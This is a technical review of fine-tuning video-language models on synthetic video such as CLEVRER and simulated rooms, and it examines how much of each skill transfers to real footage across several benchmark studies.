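CLEVRER's questions have about four options and those in CLEVRER-Humans have two, which makes guessing easier, so the drop of 48 to 69 points understates the loss. All three models scored close to what they would get by always giving the most common answer. The videos in both benchmarks come from the same simulator, so real footage can't explain the drop.

The language of the questions changed along with the idea of causation, so the whole collapse shouldn't be attributed to causation. CLEVRER's explanatory questions mention three kinds of event, whereas the new ones use 30 verbs, such as "push" and "bump". Models trained on CLEVRER had to treat many of these words as unknown. NS-DR and VRDP also relied on a parser that had learned only CLEVRER's templates, so they may have failed at parsing the questions, before judging causes at all. Keeping the original wording and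 changing only the labels would separate the two problems, but Mao and colleagues didn't run that test.

Training on the human labels hardly helped. Aloe reached 31.7% when trained on them from scratch and 32.1% when trained on CLEVRER first. It largely memorised the training questions, of which there were only 1,076, compared with more than 122,000 explanatory questions in CLEVRER. Its accuracy per option rose to 70% on the training questions but levelled off at 53.7% on the test questions, where people scored 84.5%.

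## Fine-tuning video-language models on synthetic scenes

NS-DR, VRDP and Aloe learned almost everything from CLEVRER. A pretrained video-language model has already learned from huge amounts of real images and text, so synthetic scenes only have to add what it lacks. Since 2025, several teams have fine-tuned such models on synthetic video and tested them on real footage, where most scores rose, usually by a few points. It is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the synthetic scenes themselves, because the training sets also differed in question types, label accuracy and whether they taught the model to write out its reasoning.

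### From simulator records to training examples

Most of these teams use a program to turn the simulator's record of each video into questions and answers, as CLEVRER does. The program can also write out reasoning, for example by listing a video's collisions one by one before giving the total. During fine-tuning, the model learns to produce the reasoning and the answer from the video and the question.

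Some teams then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training favours the correct ones. A common method is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The model answers the same question several times, and a program gives each response a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then compares each response with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

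Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If three of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so each correct response has an advantage of about 1.3 and each wrong one about −0.8. If the answer key were wrong, training would reward wrong responses, which is why exact simulator labels are attractive here.

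Ideally, researchers don't use scores on real footage to choose training settings, since that would tune the model to the test. He et al. trained a model on driving videos with artificial bad weather or darkness, chose the settings using synthetic validation videos, and saved the real bad-weather footage for the final test.

### Chain-of-Frames: CLEVRER as training data

*Chain-of-Frames* (Ghazanfari, Croce et al., 2025) provides the most direct test of CLEVRER as training data. It uses CLEVRER's training videos with new templates for three kinds of question. Counting questions ask for the number of collisions or moving objects, sometimes counting only those after a particular object has entered. Order questions ask which objects appeared first. A program can work out the answers because CLEVRER records whether each object is in view in each frame. Distance questions compare how far apart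 objects are.

Each reasoning step names the frame it relies on, such as the frame in which two objects collide, a style the team calls "chain-of-frames". The templates leave out CLEVRER's explanatory, predictive and counterfactual questions, so the experiment can show whether CLEVRER's scenes help a model count, order and compare distances in real footage, but not whether the causal reasoning that made CLEVRER well known also transfers.

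The full training set combines 60,503 CLEVRER examples with 103,683 examples based on real videos. The language model Llama-3.1-8B wrote the questions, reasoning and answers for the real-video examples from captions of key frames, without receiving the video. The table gives percent accuracy for two InternVL models before and after training on this mix.

| Benchmark | InternVL2.5-4B | After training | InternVL3-8B | After training |
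|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 33.5 | 36.9 | 41.0 | 51.3 |
| Video-MME | 54.7 | 59.7 | 66.5 | 73.7 |
| MVBench | 71.5 | 76.1 | 74.4 | 77.1 |
| VidHal | 77.0 | 79.2 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| EventHallusion | 67.4 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| Average | 60.8 | 64.6 | 67.0 | 72.1 |
| Average without MVBench | 58.2 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 70.8 |

VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning on 288 real indoor videos, while VidHal and EventHallusion test whether models describe things that didn't happen. The score before fine-tuning is usually the better of two results, one from a prompt asking for a direct answer and the other from a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The gains therefore aren't simply due to letting the trained model reason longer.

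On VSI-Bench, the gains are a poor match for the skills the CLEVRER templates cover. InternVL3-8B improved most on relative direction, such as whether an object would be to the left of somebody facing the sofa, although no template covers direction. Its score on those questions rose from 31.3% to 83.9%, which accounts for almost two thirds of the rise in the benchmark's average. On order of appearance, which the templates do cover, the trained model scored 43.4%, above the 38.5% the original model scored when answering directly but below the 47.1% it scored with step-by-step reasoning. Relative distance improved by almost 20 points and counting by 3, while estimates of object and room size became much less accurate. Since the training included real videos, these results can't be attributed to CLEVRER alone.

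To separate the effects of the two sources, the team trained one version of InternVL2.5-4B only on synthetic examples and another only on real ones, using about 164,000 examples for each. The synthetic version did better on most benchmarks, even though all of its training videos showed CLEVRER's plain solids. The version trained on a mix of the two beat both single-source versions on every benchmark except EventHallusion.

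This is good evidence that CLEVRER clips can improve performance on real footage without any real training videos, but weaker evidence that they are better training material than real clips. The synthetic labels were exact, while the real ones depended on a small language model's interpretation of captions. The synthetic questions covered counting, ordering and distance, all of which VSI-Bench tests, while the real ones were more about the content of the scene. Real videos with equally accurate labels for the same kinds of question might have done as well or better.

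The style of reasoning also mattered. When Ghazanfari and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-4B on the mixed set's questions and answers without the reasoning, its average (using the better prompt for each benchmark) fell from 60.9% to 59.5%. Adding reasoning without frame numbers raised it to 61.4%, and including the frame numbers raised it to 64.6%. Training on the questions and answers alone was therefore not enough. The model may have mainly learned to check particular frames before answering. It could learn this from any video with accurate frame labels, which CLEVRER provides at almost no cost.

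### CLEVRER clips inside a real benchmark

MVBench is a poor test of transfer from CLEVRER. Ghazanfari and colleagues acknowledge that 5 of its 20 tasks partly use CLEVRER's test videos, so a model trained on CLEVRER could improve on these tasks without getting better at real footage. Some of VidHal's videos also come from MVBench.

The contamination doesn't explain the overall gains. Without MVBench, InternVL3-8B's average gain rises from 5.1 points to 5.7, and InternVL2.5-4B's falls only from 3.8 to 3.6. Leaving out VidHal as well raises the gains to 8.0 and 4.1 points, respectively.

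The scores for individual MVBench tasks show the same pattern. Judging by their subjects, the five affected tasks are probably counterfactual inference, object existence, and the direction, number and attributes of moving objects. The table compares the average score on these five tasks with the average on the other 13 tasks the paper gives scores for. The "before" scores are for step-by-step reasoning.

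| Tasks | InternVL2.5-4B | After training | InternVL3-8B | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five probable CLEVRER tasks | 86.4 | 86.6 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| Other 13 tasks | 65.8 | 72.1 | 66.7 | 74.3 |

All of the improvement was on the other tasks, which makes contamination a less likely explanation for it. It is still odd that training on tens of thousands of CLEVRER examples apparently didn't help with CLEVRER's own clips. Some of the tasks that use those clips left little room to improve. InternVL2.5-4B already scored 99% on the attributes of moving objects, perhaps because its original training included similar clips. MVBench's questions also differ from the new templates, which may have limited the gain. These scores show no synthetic gain to compare with the real one, so they can't be used to calculate the share of gain retained.

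### SynRL: learning from moving shapes

*Learning Transferable Temporal Primitives for Video Reasoning via Synthetic Videos* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used even simpler scenes than CLEVRER's. Its method, SynRL, draws flat shapes with Matplotlib, a Python charting library. Twelve kinds of short video test basic perception of motion, such as which shape is faster, how often one hits a wall or how many times it rotates. Six kinds of longer video require the model to track changes. In a shell game, for example, the video may show where the objects start and every swap, but not where they end up. Other videos show only the final arrangement, so the model has to work backwards.

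A large video-language model wrote the reasoning for each example, using the video, the correct answer and a timeline of events. A second model checked the reasoning against the timeline and sent errors back for correction, up to five times. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 6,700 of these examples plus 1,000 real-video questions with answers but no reasoning. They then ran GRPO on 7,000 more synthetic questions. The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. "Overlap" is the time shared by an event's predicted and correct intervals, divided by the total time the two intervals cover.

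| Benchmark | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RexTime | Overlap (%) | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| Charades-STA | Overlap (%) | 41.9 | 47.0 |
| NExT-GQA | Overlap (%) | 23.5 | 28.1 |
| TOMATO | Accuracy (%) | 32.1 | 36.7 |
| Video-TT | Accuracy (%) | 38.9 | 40.7 |
| MVBench | Accuracy (%) | 65.4 | 67.1 |
| Video-MME | Accuracy (%) | 60.9 | 62.0 |
| Minerva | Accuracy (%) | 32.5 | 32.8 |

The model improved most at finding when an event happens. The Charades-STA result is striking because people doing chores at home look nothing like the training scenes of shapes on a blank background. Part of the gain may come from learning to state times precisely, since the training reasoning contains many timestamps. TOMATO tests several of the skills that SynRL teaches, but some of its clips may be simulated, so the gain there may not be entirely on real footage. On Minerva, a benchmark of complex reasoning,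 the gain was too small to mean much. A second round of reinforcement learning, on longer and harder synthetic videos, brought the Minerva score to 33.5%.

Training on only some of the skills changed which benchmarks improved. Examples about direction, speed and path raised the model's score by 3.4 points on VSI-Bench and 4.2 on MVBench's moving-object tasks, but by only 0.8 on its action tasks. The moving-object tasks probably use CLEVRER clips, so the 4.2-point gain may be transfer from one kind of synthetic video to another. Examples about keeping track of changes helped more on TOMATO (3.8 points).

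SynRL's gains on harder questions come from its synthetic videos rather than the 1,000 real videos in its usual mix. The original model averaged 35.5% on TOMATO and Video-TT. Training on the usual mix raised this to 38.7%, and training on synthetic videos alone raised it to 39.2%. The real videos seem to matter more for general questions. The average gain on three other benchmarks was 1.5 points with them and 0.7 without.

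The model didn't need to imitate the much larger model that wrote the reasoning in order to improve. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the written reasoning and used only reinforcement learning, on 15,000 synthetic questions, the model averaged 39.0% on TOMATO and Video-TT. It did need more questions without the written reasoning, scoring 37.1% when trained on 7,000.

### The comparison with Video-R1

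Jiang and colleagues also claim that their 7,700 examples beat 165,000 "real-world" ones. The larger set comes from *Video-R1* (Feng, Gong and colleagues, 2025), which used it to prepare a model for reinforcement learning. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B after fine-tuning on each set, without reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | Original model | Video-R1's 165,000 examples | SynRL's 7,700 examples |
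|---|---|---|---|
| TOMATO | 32.1 | 28.2 | 34.2 |
| Vinoground | 40.8 | 36.6 | 42.6 |
| MVBench | 65.4 | 64.7 | 66.1 |
| TVBench | 51.9 | 51.2 | 52.8 |
| Charades-STA (overlap) | 41.9 | 41.4 | 43.4 |

Video-R1's examples made the model worse on all five, but that doesn't establish that synthetic video is better than real video, partly because much of Video-R1's data isn't video. The 165,000 examples were filtered from a set of about 260,000, of which only 116,000 use video. The rest use still images, including charts, maths problems and scanned text.

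Video-R1's video data is also partly synthetic. Its Hugging Face dataset page, *Video R1 data*, lists CLEVRER as one of five video folders, alongside STAR and three other collections. CLEVRER's share is unclear, but the comparison is between a mostly synthetic set and a mixed one. Such mixing is common enough that researchers should check for it before treating any large training set as real footage. *Video-R2* (2025), for example, combines CLEVRER with real-video datasets in its 15,271 training examples.

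The accuracy of the reasoning is probably a bigger problem. Feng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-72B write the reasoning and removed poor results with basic rules. Jiang and colleagues found invented events and wrong descriptions of motion in that reasoning. They had checked their own against exact timelines, so their result is better evidence that accurate labels help than that synthetic images do. To separate the two effects, they would need real videos with reasoning checked just as carefully.

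The comparison also tests Video-R1's data at the fine-tuning stage, where it helps least. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 165,000 examples, three of six benchmark scores rose and three fell, compared with the original model reasoning step by step on 16 frames. After reinforcement learning, all six scores were higher than the original model's.

Even the finished Video-R1 is a fairly weak baseline, though. *VideoLatent* (2026) compared it with the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B without step-by-step prompting, using 64 frames per video. Video-R1 scored 2.3 points lower on MVBench and 1.3 lower on Video-MME, but 3.1 higher on Video-TT. Asking the original model to reason step by step had lowered its scores on MVBench and Video-MME, which made Video-R1's improvement look larger.

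### SIMS-V: simulated rooms for real rooms

In *SIMS-V*, Brown, Ray and colleagues (2025) made their synthetic videos resemble the test footage instead of using abstract scenes. They generated 1,261 indoor scenes, each with several rooms and dozens of objects, and recorded video from a virtual camera moving through every room. They used the simulator's record of object positions to generate about 200,000 question-answer pairs. They also copied the wording of VSI-Bench's questions so that unfamiliar phrasing would not hide a skill the model had learned.

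Brown and colleagues first trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 5,000 examples of one question type at a time. Training on each type mostly improved the matching part of VSI-Bench. Multiple-choice questions about order of appearance raised that score by 28.9 points. Open-ended questions about absolute distance, in metres, raised their own score by 16.9 points and the room-size score by 12.2. But training on counting questions lowered the open-ended counting score by 22.4 points, even though the simulated labels were exact. They suggest this may be because their simulated scenes contain a greater variety of objects than VSI-Bench does.

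The team then chose three question types that covered different skills: absolute distance, relative direction and order of appearance. At every training size they tried, this mix beat one that copied VSI-Bench's balance of question types. Training on 25,000 examples raised the average score from 36.0% to 44.4%, and 5,000 were enough for most of that gain. The next table gives the results for each task with 25,000 examples.

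| VSI-Bench task | In the training mix? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of appearance | Yes | 31.9 | 58.3 |
| Absolute distance | Yes | 15.2 | 35.2 |
| Relative direction | Yes | 42.4 | 47.3 |
| Room size | No | 24.1 | 38.1 |
| Relative distance | No | 44.1 | 53.8 |
| Route planning | No | 33.5 | 35.1 |
| Object count | No | 49.7 | 46.5 |
| Object size | No | 46.9 | 41.2 |

SIMS-V trained directly on relative direction, in realistic rooms, and gained 4.9 points. Its final score of 47.3% is no better than the 47.9% from always giving the most common answer. It would therefore be surprising if CLEVRER's templates, which don't ask about direction, had caused InternVL3-8B's rise to 83.9% in Chain-of-Frames. The reasoning style or the real videos in the Chain-of-Frames training mix are likelier explanations.

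Brown and colleagues chose their three question types partly from VSI-Bench scores, so the gain on VSI-Bench may slightly overstate the benefit of training. The model still gained 7.7 points on a version of the benchmark designed to remove questions that can be answered without the video, so the gain isn't mainly due to shortcuts in the wording. Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. LLaVA-Video-7B gained 8.6 points on OpenEQA, which tests questions about surroundings, while a second model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, gained 0.1. Video-MME scores barely changed for either model. As with SynRL, the benefit was largest on questions similar to the training tasks.

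### Generated video without exact labels

An AI video generator can produce more varied scenes than a simulator, but its videos don't come with a record of what they show. For *SynMulti*, Rahman, Liao and Sigal (2026) animated photographs with a video generator and used about 5,000 of the resulting clips for training. ChatGPT wrote questions and answers, along with captions that included a prediction of what would happen next. The object counts came from labels on the original photographs.

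Training on the questions and answers reduced the average counting error from 0.97 to 0.76 objects on LV-VIS, a real-video dataset, but increased it from 0.39 to 0.68 on YouTube-VIS, another real-video dataset. By one measure, answers to other questions became more similar to the correct answers on both datasets.

Inaccurate labels may have contributed to the mixed counting results. One published example is labelled as containing three trains, but the answer to its question about the number of trains is "one". Objects can also enter or leave the frame when the photograph is animated, which makes the original count wrong. These clips are not synthetic video in the strict sense, because their exact contents are unknown, unlike those of CLEVRER or SynRL videos.

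### Does pretraining already supply the perception?

Jiang and colleagues argue that pretrained models already recognise real scenes well enough and mainly lack the ability to reason about change over time. If so, synthetic training videos don't have to look realistic. Videos of moving shapes only have to teach the missing skill, which the model can then apply to objects it already recognises in real footage, such as home videos.

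Chain-of-Frames provides the strongest support. Ghazanfari and colleagues froze InternVL2.5-4B's vision encoder, the part that turns each frame into features, and trained only the language model and the layers connecting the two. The model still gained 3.8 points on average, so it must have made better use of visual features it already had. SIMS-V is less informative on this point because Brown and colleagues also trained the vision encoder.

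SynRL's simple shapes also fit the explanation, since they could hardly have taught the model to recognise kitchens or people. Training did more than help the model choose consistently among answers it could already give. When Jiang and colleagues had the original Qwen3-VL-4B answer each question four times, at least one response was correct on 37.8% of questions, averaged across TOMATO and Video-TT. After training, the model got 38.7% right with a single response.

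But recognising objects is only part of perception. In Jiang and colleagues' own example of what models lack, Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly describes the path of a simple shape. This is a failure to perceive motion, even without clutter or bad light. Modular systems had similar trouble on STAR, where tools for finding objects worked much better than tools for recognising actions. It is probably more accurate to say that pretraining supplies good recognition of objects and scenes but much weaker perception of how they change.

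Synthetic training could also help for reasons unrelated to perception, such as teaching the model how to present an answer. Ghazanfari and colleagues ran a wrong-answer control in SYNCR, and it lowered scores, so format alone didn't explain their gains. SynRL and SIMS-V have no equivalent control. A direct test of the perception argument would keep the motion, questions and reasoning the same and change only the appearance, for example by rendering each scene once with plain shapes and once with realistic objects. If both versions produced equal gains on real footage, realistic appearance would matter little for the skill being tested.

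## Which trained skills carry over and which do not

An average gain on a real-video benchmark can come from a large improvement in one skill and none in several others. SYNCR's training study separates these skills because Ghazanfari and colleagues asked similar questions about CLEVRER clips, other simulated scenes and real recordings. They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 15,960 synthetic examples from all eight SYNCR tasks, keeping the vision encoder frozen and training the model to answer without any reasoning. Its average accuracy on held-out synthetic videos rose from 32.6% to 61.6%.

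### Putting clips in order

All of the model's ordering examples came from CLEVRER. The table shows its ordering accuracy, in percent, on CLEVRER and on other footage. The last column gives each gain divided by the 43.0-point gain on CLEVRER. EPFL is a set of low-resolution recordings of pedestrians.

| Footage | Before | After | Gain | Share of gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER | 55.0 | 98.0 | 43.0 | – |
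| Kubric (simulated) | 35.5 | 95.5 | 60.0 | 140% |
| Habitat routes (simulated) | 55.5 | 71.0 | 15.5 | 36% |
| Habitat walkthroughs (simulated) | 41.5 | 50.5 | 9.0 | 21% |
| Panoptic (real) | 28.5 | 47.5 | 19.0 | 44% |
| EPFL (real) | 33.0 | 42.5 | 9.5 | 22% |
| Assembly101 (real) | 35.5 | 44.5 | 9.0 | 21% |

Kubric's share exceeds 100% because the untrained model did worse there than on CLEVRER, while the trained one did about equally well on both.

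The model lost most of its gain on Habitat's rendered walkthroughs, just as it did on Assembly101's filmed videos, so the change from rendered to filmed images can't be the only obstacle. Kubric's scenes resemble CLEVRER's, with solids that move and collide for five seconds. Habitat's walkthroughs last 20 seconds, and only the camera moves. The model may have learned to order clips by how objects move and collide, which is little help when the objects stay still. Other tasks in its training set used both simulators, though, so neither was completely new to it.

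The gains on real footage are modest but consistent. Qwen3-VL-4B gained 19.0 points on Assembly101 and 16.5 on Panoptic. InternVL3.5-8B gained 14.0 and 20.5 points, which are 25% and 37% of its 56-point gain on CLEVRER. Ordering also improved on benchmarks that Ghazanfari and colleagues didn't build. On VSI-Bench's questions about which objects appear first in a single video, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 54.0% to 68.5% and InternVL3.5-8B from 46.0% to 52.0%.

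### Other skills on real footage

Ghazanfari and colleagues also built real-footage versions of five other tasks, some with rather different questions. The table gives Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy in percent, and the last column gives InternVL3.5-8B's gain on the same real questions. Guessing would score 25% on every real set. nuScenes is a driving dataset recorded by six cameras on one vehicle.

| Task | Synthetic, before and after | Real footage | Before | After | InternVL3.5-8B gain |
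|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the same object in another clip | 43.5, 73.0 | nuScenes | 41.7 | 65.0 | +13.6 |
| Find the same person in another view | 43.5, 73.0 | Panoptic | 11.0 | 18.5 | +6.5 |
| Find the fastest object | 21.0, 75.0 | nuScenes | 29.0 | 41.1 | +21.0 |
| Compare distances | 27.0, 39.5 | nuScenes | 58.6 | 61.4 | 0.0 |
| Align camera views in time | 31.5, 70.0 | EPFL | 8.5 | 26.5 | −5.0 |
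| Count distinct objects | 30.5, 34.5 | nuScenes | 17.9 | 31.8 | −3.9 |

Finding the same object carried over better than ordering did. On nuScenes, Qwen3-VL-8B retained 79% of its synthetic gain, although that test has only 103 questions. The result on the Panoptic version was much worse, but that test requires more than recognition. Each question identifies a person by how close they are to the first camera, such as second nearest, and the model must give their distance rank from the second camera. A model could recognise the person and still get both distances wrong.

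Judging speed is a more surprising success, since most models scored at or below chance on it without training. After training, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 75% in simulation, above the 68% that people scored on a smaller set of the same questions. It kept 22% of its gain on nuScenes, where the camera moves as well as the objects. Qwen3-VL-4B gained only 4.8 points on nuScenes, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

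Skill at aligning camera views did not carry over to EPFL. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 18.0 points there, 47% of its 38.5-point gain in simulation, but it started far below chance and only reached chance. InternVL3.5-8B, which had reached 85% in simulation, fell from 30% to 25% on EPFL. New camera positions alone don't explain the failure, because Qwen3-VL-8B still scored 74.5% when Ghazanfari and colleagues moved the virtual cameras and changed their focal lengths. People walking offer fewer distinct moments to match between views than collisions do. The team gave no human scores for EPFL, so the task may also be close to impossible at that resolution.

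Counting is the least certain case. On nuScenes, the model has to count the distinct objects of one kind, such as trucks, across six cameras. In about 80% of the questions, at least one object is visible to two or more cameras, so adding up the counts from each camera would count it more than once. Ghazanfari and colleagues compared accuracy with six cameras and with one. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 7.8 points higher with six cameras before training and 17.3 points higher after, which could mean that it had learned to match views of the same object. However, they could not confirm the increase in two repeat training runs, and InternVL3.5-8B's advantage from the extra cameras shrank. Extra cameras also capture objects that a single camera misses, so a model can benefit from them without matching views. Training had also added only 4 points to counting in simulation, so there was little skill to carry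 over.

### What the controls rule out

The model trained on wrong answers got worse at every SYNCR task, and its ordering score on Assembly101 fell from 35.5% to 28.0%. This is weaker evidence against a format effect than it seems, because the answers were always wrong and training may have taught the model to avoid correct ones. Its 5% score on the speed task, far below chance, is consistent with this. Answers chosen without regard to the video, some of them correct by luck, would have been a more neutral control.

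A test with new answer formats gives stronger evidence of transfer. It used questions from CrossVid, a real-video benchmark, about the order of steps in a procedure. After training on SYNCR, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 10.0 points when it answered in SYNCR's format, 19.0 when it answered with a string of letters, and 8.0 when it answered in a sentence. InternVL3.5-8B gained 28 to 31 points in each format. SYNCR's training examples don't include letter strings or sentences as answers, so the models must have learned more than how to write the answer.

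Ghazanfari and colleagues also trained a copy on the same number of examples from SAT, a dataset of spatial questions. The copy's ordering accuracy fell by 5.5 points on both Assembly101 and Panoptic, so extra training on just any visual questions doesn't produce the gain. The comparison puts SAT at a slight disadvantage because it consists of still images, which the team had to turn into one-second clips.

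Without the videos, the trained model scored close to chance on all eight synthetic tasks except route planning. Training raised route-planning scores by 27.0 points with the videos and 17.0 without them, so much of that improvement may come from patterns in the text. Route-planning results on real footage are also inconsistent. On 64 VSI-Bench questions about routes, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 12.5 points and Qwen3-VL-4B lost 6.2.

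### Predicting the next frame in another simulator

SYNCR doesn't test prediction, the skill CLEVRER is best known for. In *DynaPix*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to watch the start of a collision video and choose the true future frame from four options. They generated 10,000 scenes modelled on CLEVRER's. Some questions are about the moment just after a collision, some about the scene one or two seconds later, and some about a short period after some activity, whether or not anything happens in that period. A language model turned the simulator's record of each scene into written reasoning, which Qwen3-VL-8B learned to produce before its answer.

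Nguyen and colleagues then tested the model, without further training, on scenes from MOVi-A, a set of Kubric videos, and from Physion. This tests transfer between simulators, and they acknowledge that transfer to real footage remains untested.

| Test scenes | Questions | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own simulator | All | 42.1 | 86.7 |
| Own simulator | After a collision | 64.7 | 92.4 |
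| Own simulator | After a set time | 27.3 | 45.4 |
| MOVi-A | All | 39.3 | 48.1 |
| MOVi-A | After an event | 72.8 | 89.3 |
| MOVi-A | After a set time | 30.2 | 36.8 |
| Physion | All | 17.5 | 48.4 |

Overall scores are a misleading measure of how much skill transferred. By that measure, the model kept 20% of its gain on MOVi-A and 69% on Physion. But questions about a short period, which make up 72% of the home test and improved most, by 55 points, do not appear in either transfer set. Within each question type, the model kept about 60% of its gain on event questions in MOVi-A and 36% on elapsed-time questions. The Physion figure is high partly because the model's starting score was well below the 25% expected by chance.

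The model had trouble with elapsed time even in the simulator it was trained on. Training raised accuracy from 28.8% to 64.0% for frames one second ahead, but only from 26.6% to 37.6% for frames two seconds ahead. People chose the right frame for 83.3% of the elapsed-time questions in a small sample, so the task is possible.

The training text may be part of the reason. Nguyen and colleagues removed every coordinate, time and other number from it, leaving descriptions such as which object moves faster. A model can use these to work out which objects will collide, but not how far a ball will roll in two seconds. Event questions may also be easier to answer from appearance. VLM2Vec, which only measures how well an image matches the video and question, got 71.1% of the collision questions right without any training on DynaPix, more than Qwen3-VL-8B did without that training.

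### From one block-tower task to another

A model that has learned some physics should be able to use it in a new task about the same objects. Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (*Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, 2026) tested this with rendered towers of two to four coloured cubes. Nearly all their tests use single still images, so they measure physical judgement more than video reasoning.

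One study trained separate copies of Qwen3-VL-8B to judge whether a tower is stable, or to say how far to move either a misplaced top block or a block lying beside the tower. Some copies learned from correct examples, and others learned by trial and error with GRPO, which rewarded each answer based on how stable the resulting tower would be. The researchers expected trial and error to teach more general physics, much as children learn by playing with blocks.

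With both methods, the model performed almost perfectly on the task it had trained on, but the skill did not reliably carry over to other tasks. Copies trained to move the top block scored about zero when they had to move the block on the floor (between −0.15 and −0.26, out of a maximum of 20), although both tasks require the same kind of number and differ only in that the second needs larger ones. Training on examples of moving the top block helped a little with judging stability, with a score of 62.4% against 50% for guessing. For the GRPO copy, the paper gives two different scores, 62.4% and 78.8%.

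The test on real images used 100 photographs of wooden towers from Lerer, Gross and Fergus's 2016 study. The copies trained to judge stability scored 60% and 59% on the photographs, down from 94.3% and 96.9% on rendered towers. With only 100 photographs, those scores are barely distinguishable from guessing. However, the networks in the 2016 study, which were trained on simulated towers, did about as well as people on real ones, so simulated towers can teach this skill.

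The simplicity of the new images is a likely reason for the difference. The camera and block size never change and only one block is out of line, so a few pixels along one horizontal line are enough to tell whether the tower is stable. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues acknowledge this shortcut, which would not work on a photograph taken from a different position. They also found that a simple classifier could read a rendered tower's stability from the untrained model's internal activations, even though the model often answered wrongly. Training taught the model to use this information in only one task.

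Some of what the models learned may be more general than these scores suggest. An older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned to judge stability in fewer steps if it had first learned to move the top block. But Schulze Buschoff and colleagues report that in their 2025 study, supervised fine-tuning also improved performance on the trained task without teaching models general physical rules. SYNCR gives no reason to prefer trial-and-error training either, since GRPO raised Qwen3-VL-8B's ordering accuracy on CLEVRER to 79.0% but added only 3.0 points on Assembly101 and 5.0 on Panoptic.

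### From artificial to real bad weather

Transfer should be easier when only the appearance of the footage is artificial. He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on GRAPE-Bench's artificially degraded videos, which include blurred scenes of daily life as well as driving, then tested it on the real driving footage. They compared three ways of training:

| Training | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog | All real videos |
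|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 74.9 | 77.3 | 84.0 | 76.7 |
| Answers only | 79.2 | 79.0 | 81.8 | 86.8 | 81.1 |
| Reasoning and answers | 74.6 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 78.1 |
| Reasoning, then a clean-video teacher | 77.2 | 78.9 | 81.7 | 86.3 | 80.4 |

In the last method, the model writes a response to the degraded video while a frozen copy of it, the teacher, receives the clean video and the correct answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities for each next word towards the teacher's. This reversed most of the loss from written reasoning, but plain answers still did slightly better and took about half the computing time.

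More training on the synthetic data could make the model worse on real footage. At the highest learning rate, training for two passes through the data instead of half a pass raised accuracy on synthetic validation questions from 85.7% to 87.4%, but lowered accuracy on real videos from 77.8% to 75.0%, below the untrained model's. Two passes at the lowest learning rate gave almost the same synthetic score, 87.3%, but 81.8% on real videos, so a developer with only synthetic questions could not have told the two models apart.

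It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from practice with bad weather. The training questions have the same three difficulty levels as the test questions, so training on them with the original, clean videos might have helped nearly as much. He and colleagues had the clean videos but did not report this comparison.

### Does the type of reasoning matter more than the subject?

The studies so far differ in models, scenes and questions at once. *WOVEN* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the subject and the type of reasoning separately. It uses a video generator to show the results of actions such as moving an object or turning the camera, and divides the training set into eleven subsets of about 2,000 questions each. The questions in some subsets are about an action's result or the action that caused a change. Others are about what a different action would have done, or about the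 order of frames. As with SynMulti, nobody has an exact record of what the generated clips contain.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each subset and measured how its scores changed on 26 other benchmarks. They then compared the patterns of gains, after adjusting for how much each benchmark improved overall. Subsets that taught the same family of reasoning had similar patterns, with an average correlation of 0.32. Subsets that shared only a type of action were no more alike (−0.22) than subsets that shared neither (−0.23).

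Transfer between skills was weakest for those involving time. Only the four training subsets about time taught the model to find the frames immediately before and after a given one, raising accuracy from 25.7% to between 55.6% and 58.7%. Even within those subsets, practice at ordering frames didn't help with finding neighbouring frames, or vice versa. Training on objects that move without anyone acting on them, the subject of CLEVRER, transferred poorly to questions about people and robots. It lowered accuracy by 10.2 points on WorldPrediction, a benchmark about the results of actions, whereas training on the effects of handling objects raised it by 8.1 points.

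Fan and colleagues then used these findings to choose training mixtures in advance for new benchmarks. On questions about actions, the untrained model scored 31.1%. Training on the chosen mixture raised the score to 37.9%, only 1.5 points above the 36.4% from an unselected mixture with a bit of everything. Training mainly on passive events raised it to 33.2%.

These results are better evidence of which skills go together than of transfer to real footage, because the benchmarks include synthetic ones such as IntPhys 2. The figure of 22 benchmarks improved out of 26 also relies on picking the best training subset for each benchmark, whereas training on the full set improved 12. The learned skill was also fragile. After full training, the model scored 88.2% on entirely new kinds of scene, but only 38.3% when Fan and colleagues changed the starting arrangement or appearance of familiar ones.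 People scored about 98% on the altered scenes.

### Why some skills carry over

How well a model performs a skill before synthetic training seems to affect whether that skill carries over. Qwen3-VL-8B was well above chance at finding the same object on both synthetic and real footage, and that skill carried over best. It was near or below chance at aligning camera views on both, and that skill didn't carry over at all. But prior ability isn't essential, since ordering on Panoptic and judging speed on nuScenes both started near chance and improved. The block towers show that it isn't sufficient either.

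Whether the new footage contains the visual cue that worked in training fits the results better than whether the question format matches. Ordering carried over almost completely to Kubric, where objects also collide, and the DynaPix model did better when a collision marked the moment in question. Ordering gains also survived a change of answer format, while ordering on Habitat and aligning views on EPFL improved little or not at all even with the training format unchanged. However, the cue explanation was made after the results were known, and none of the studies varied the cue on its own.

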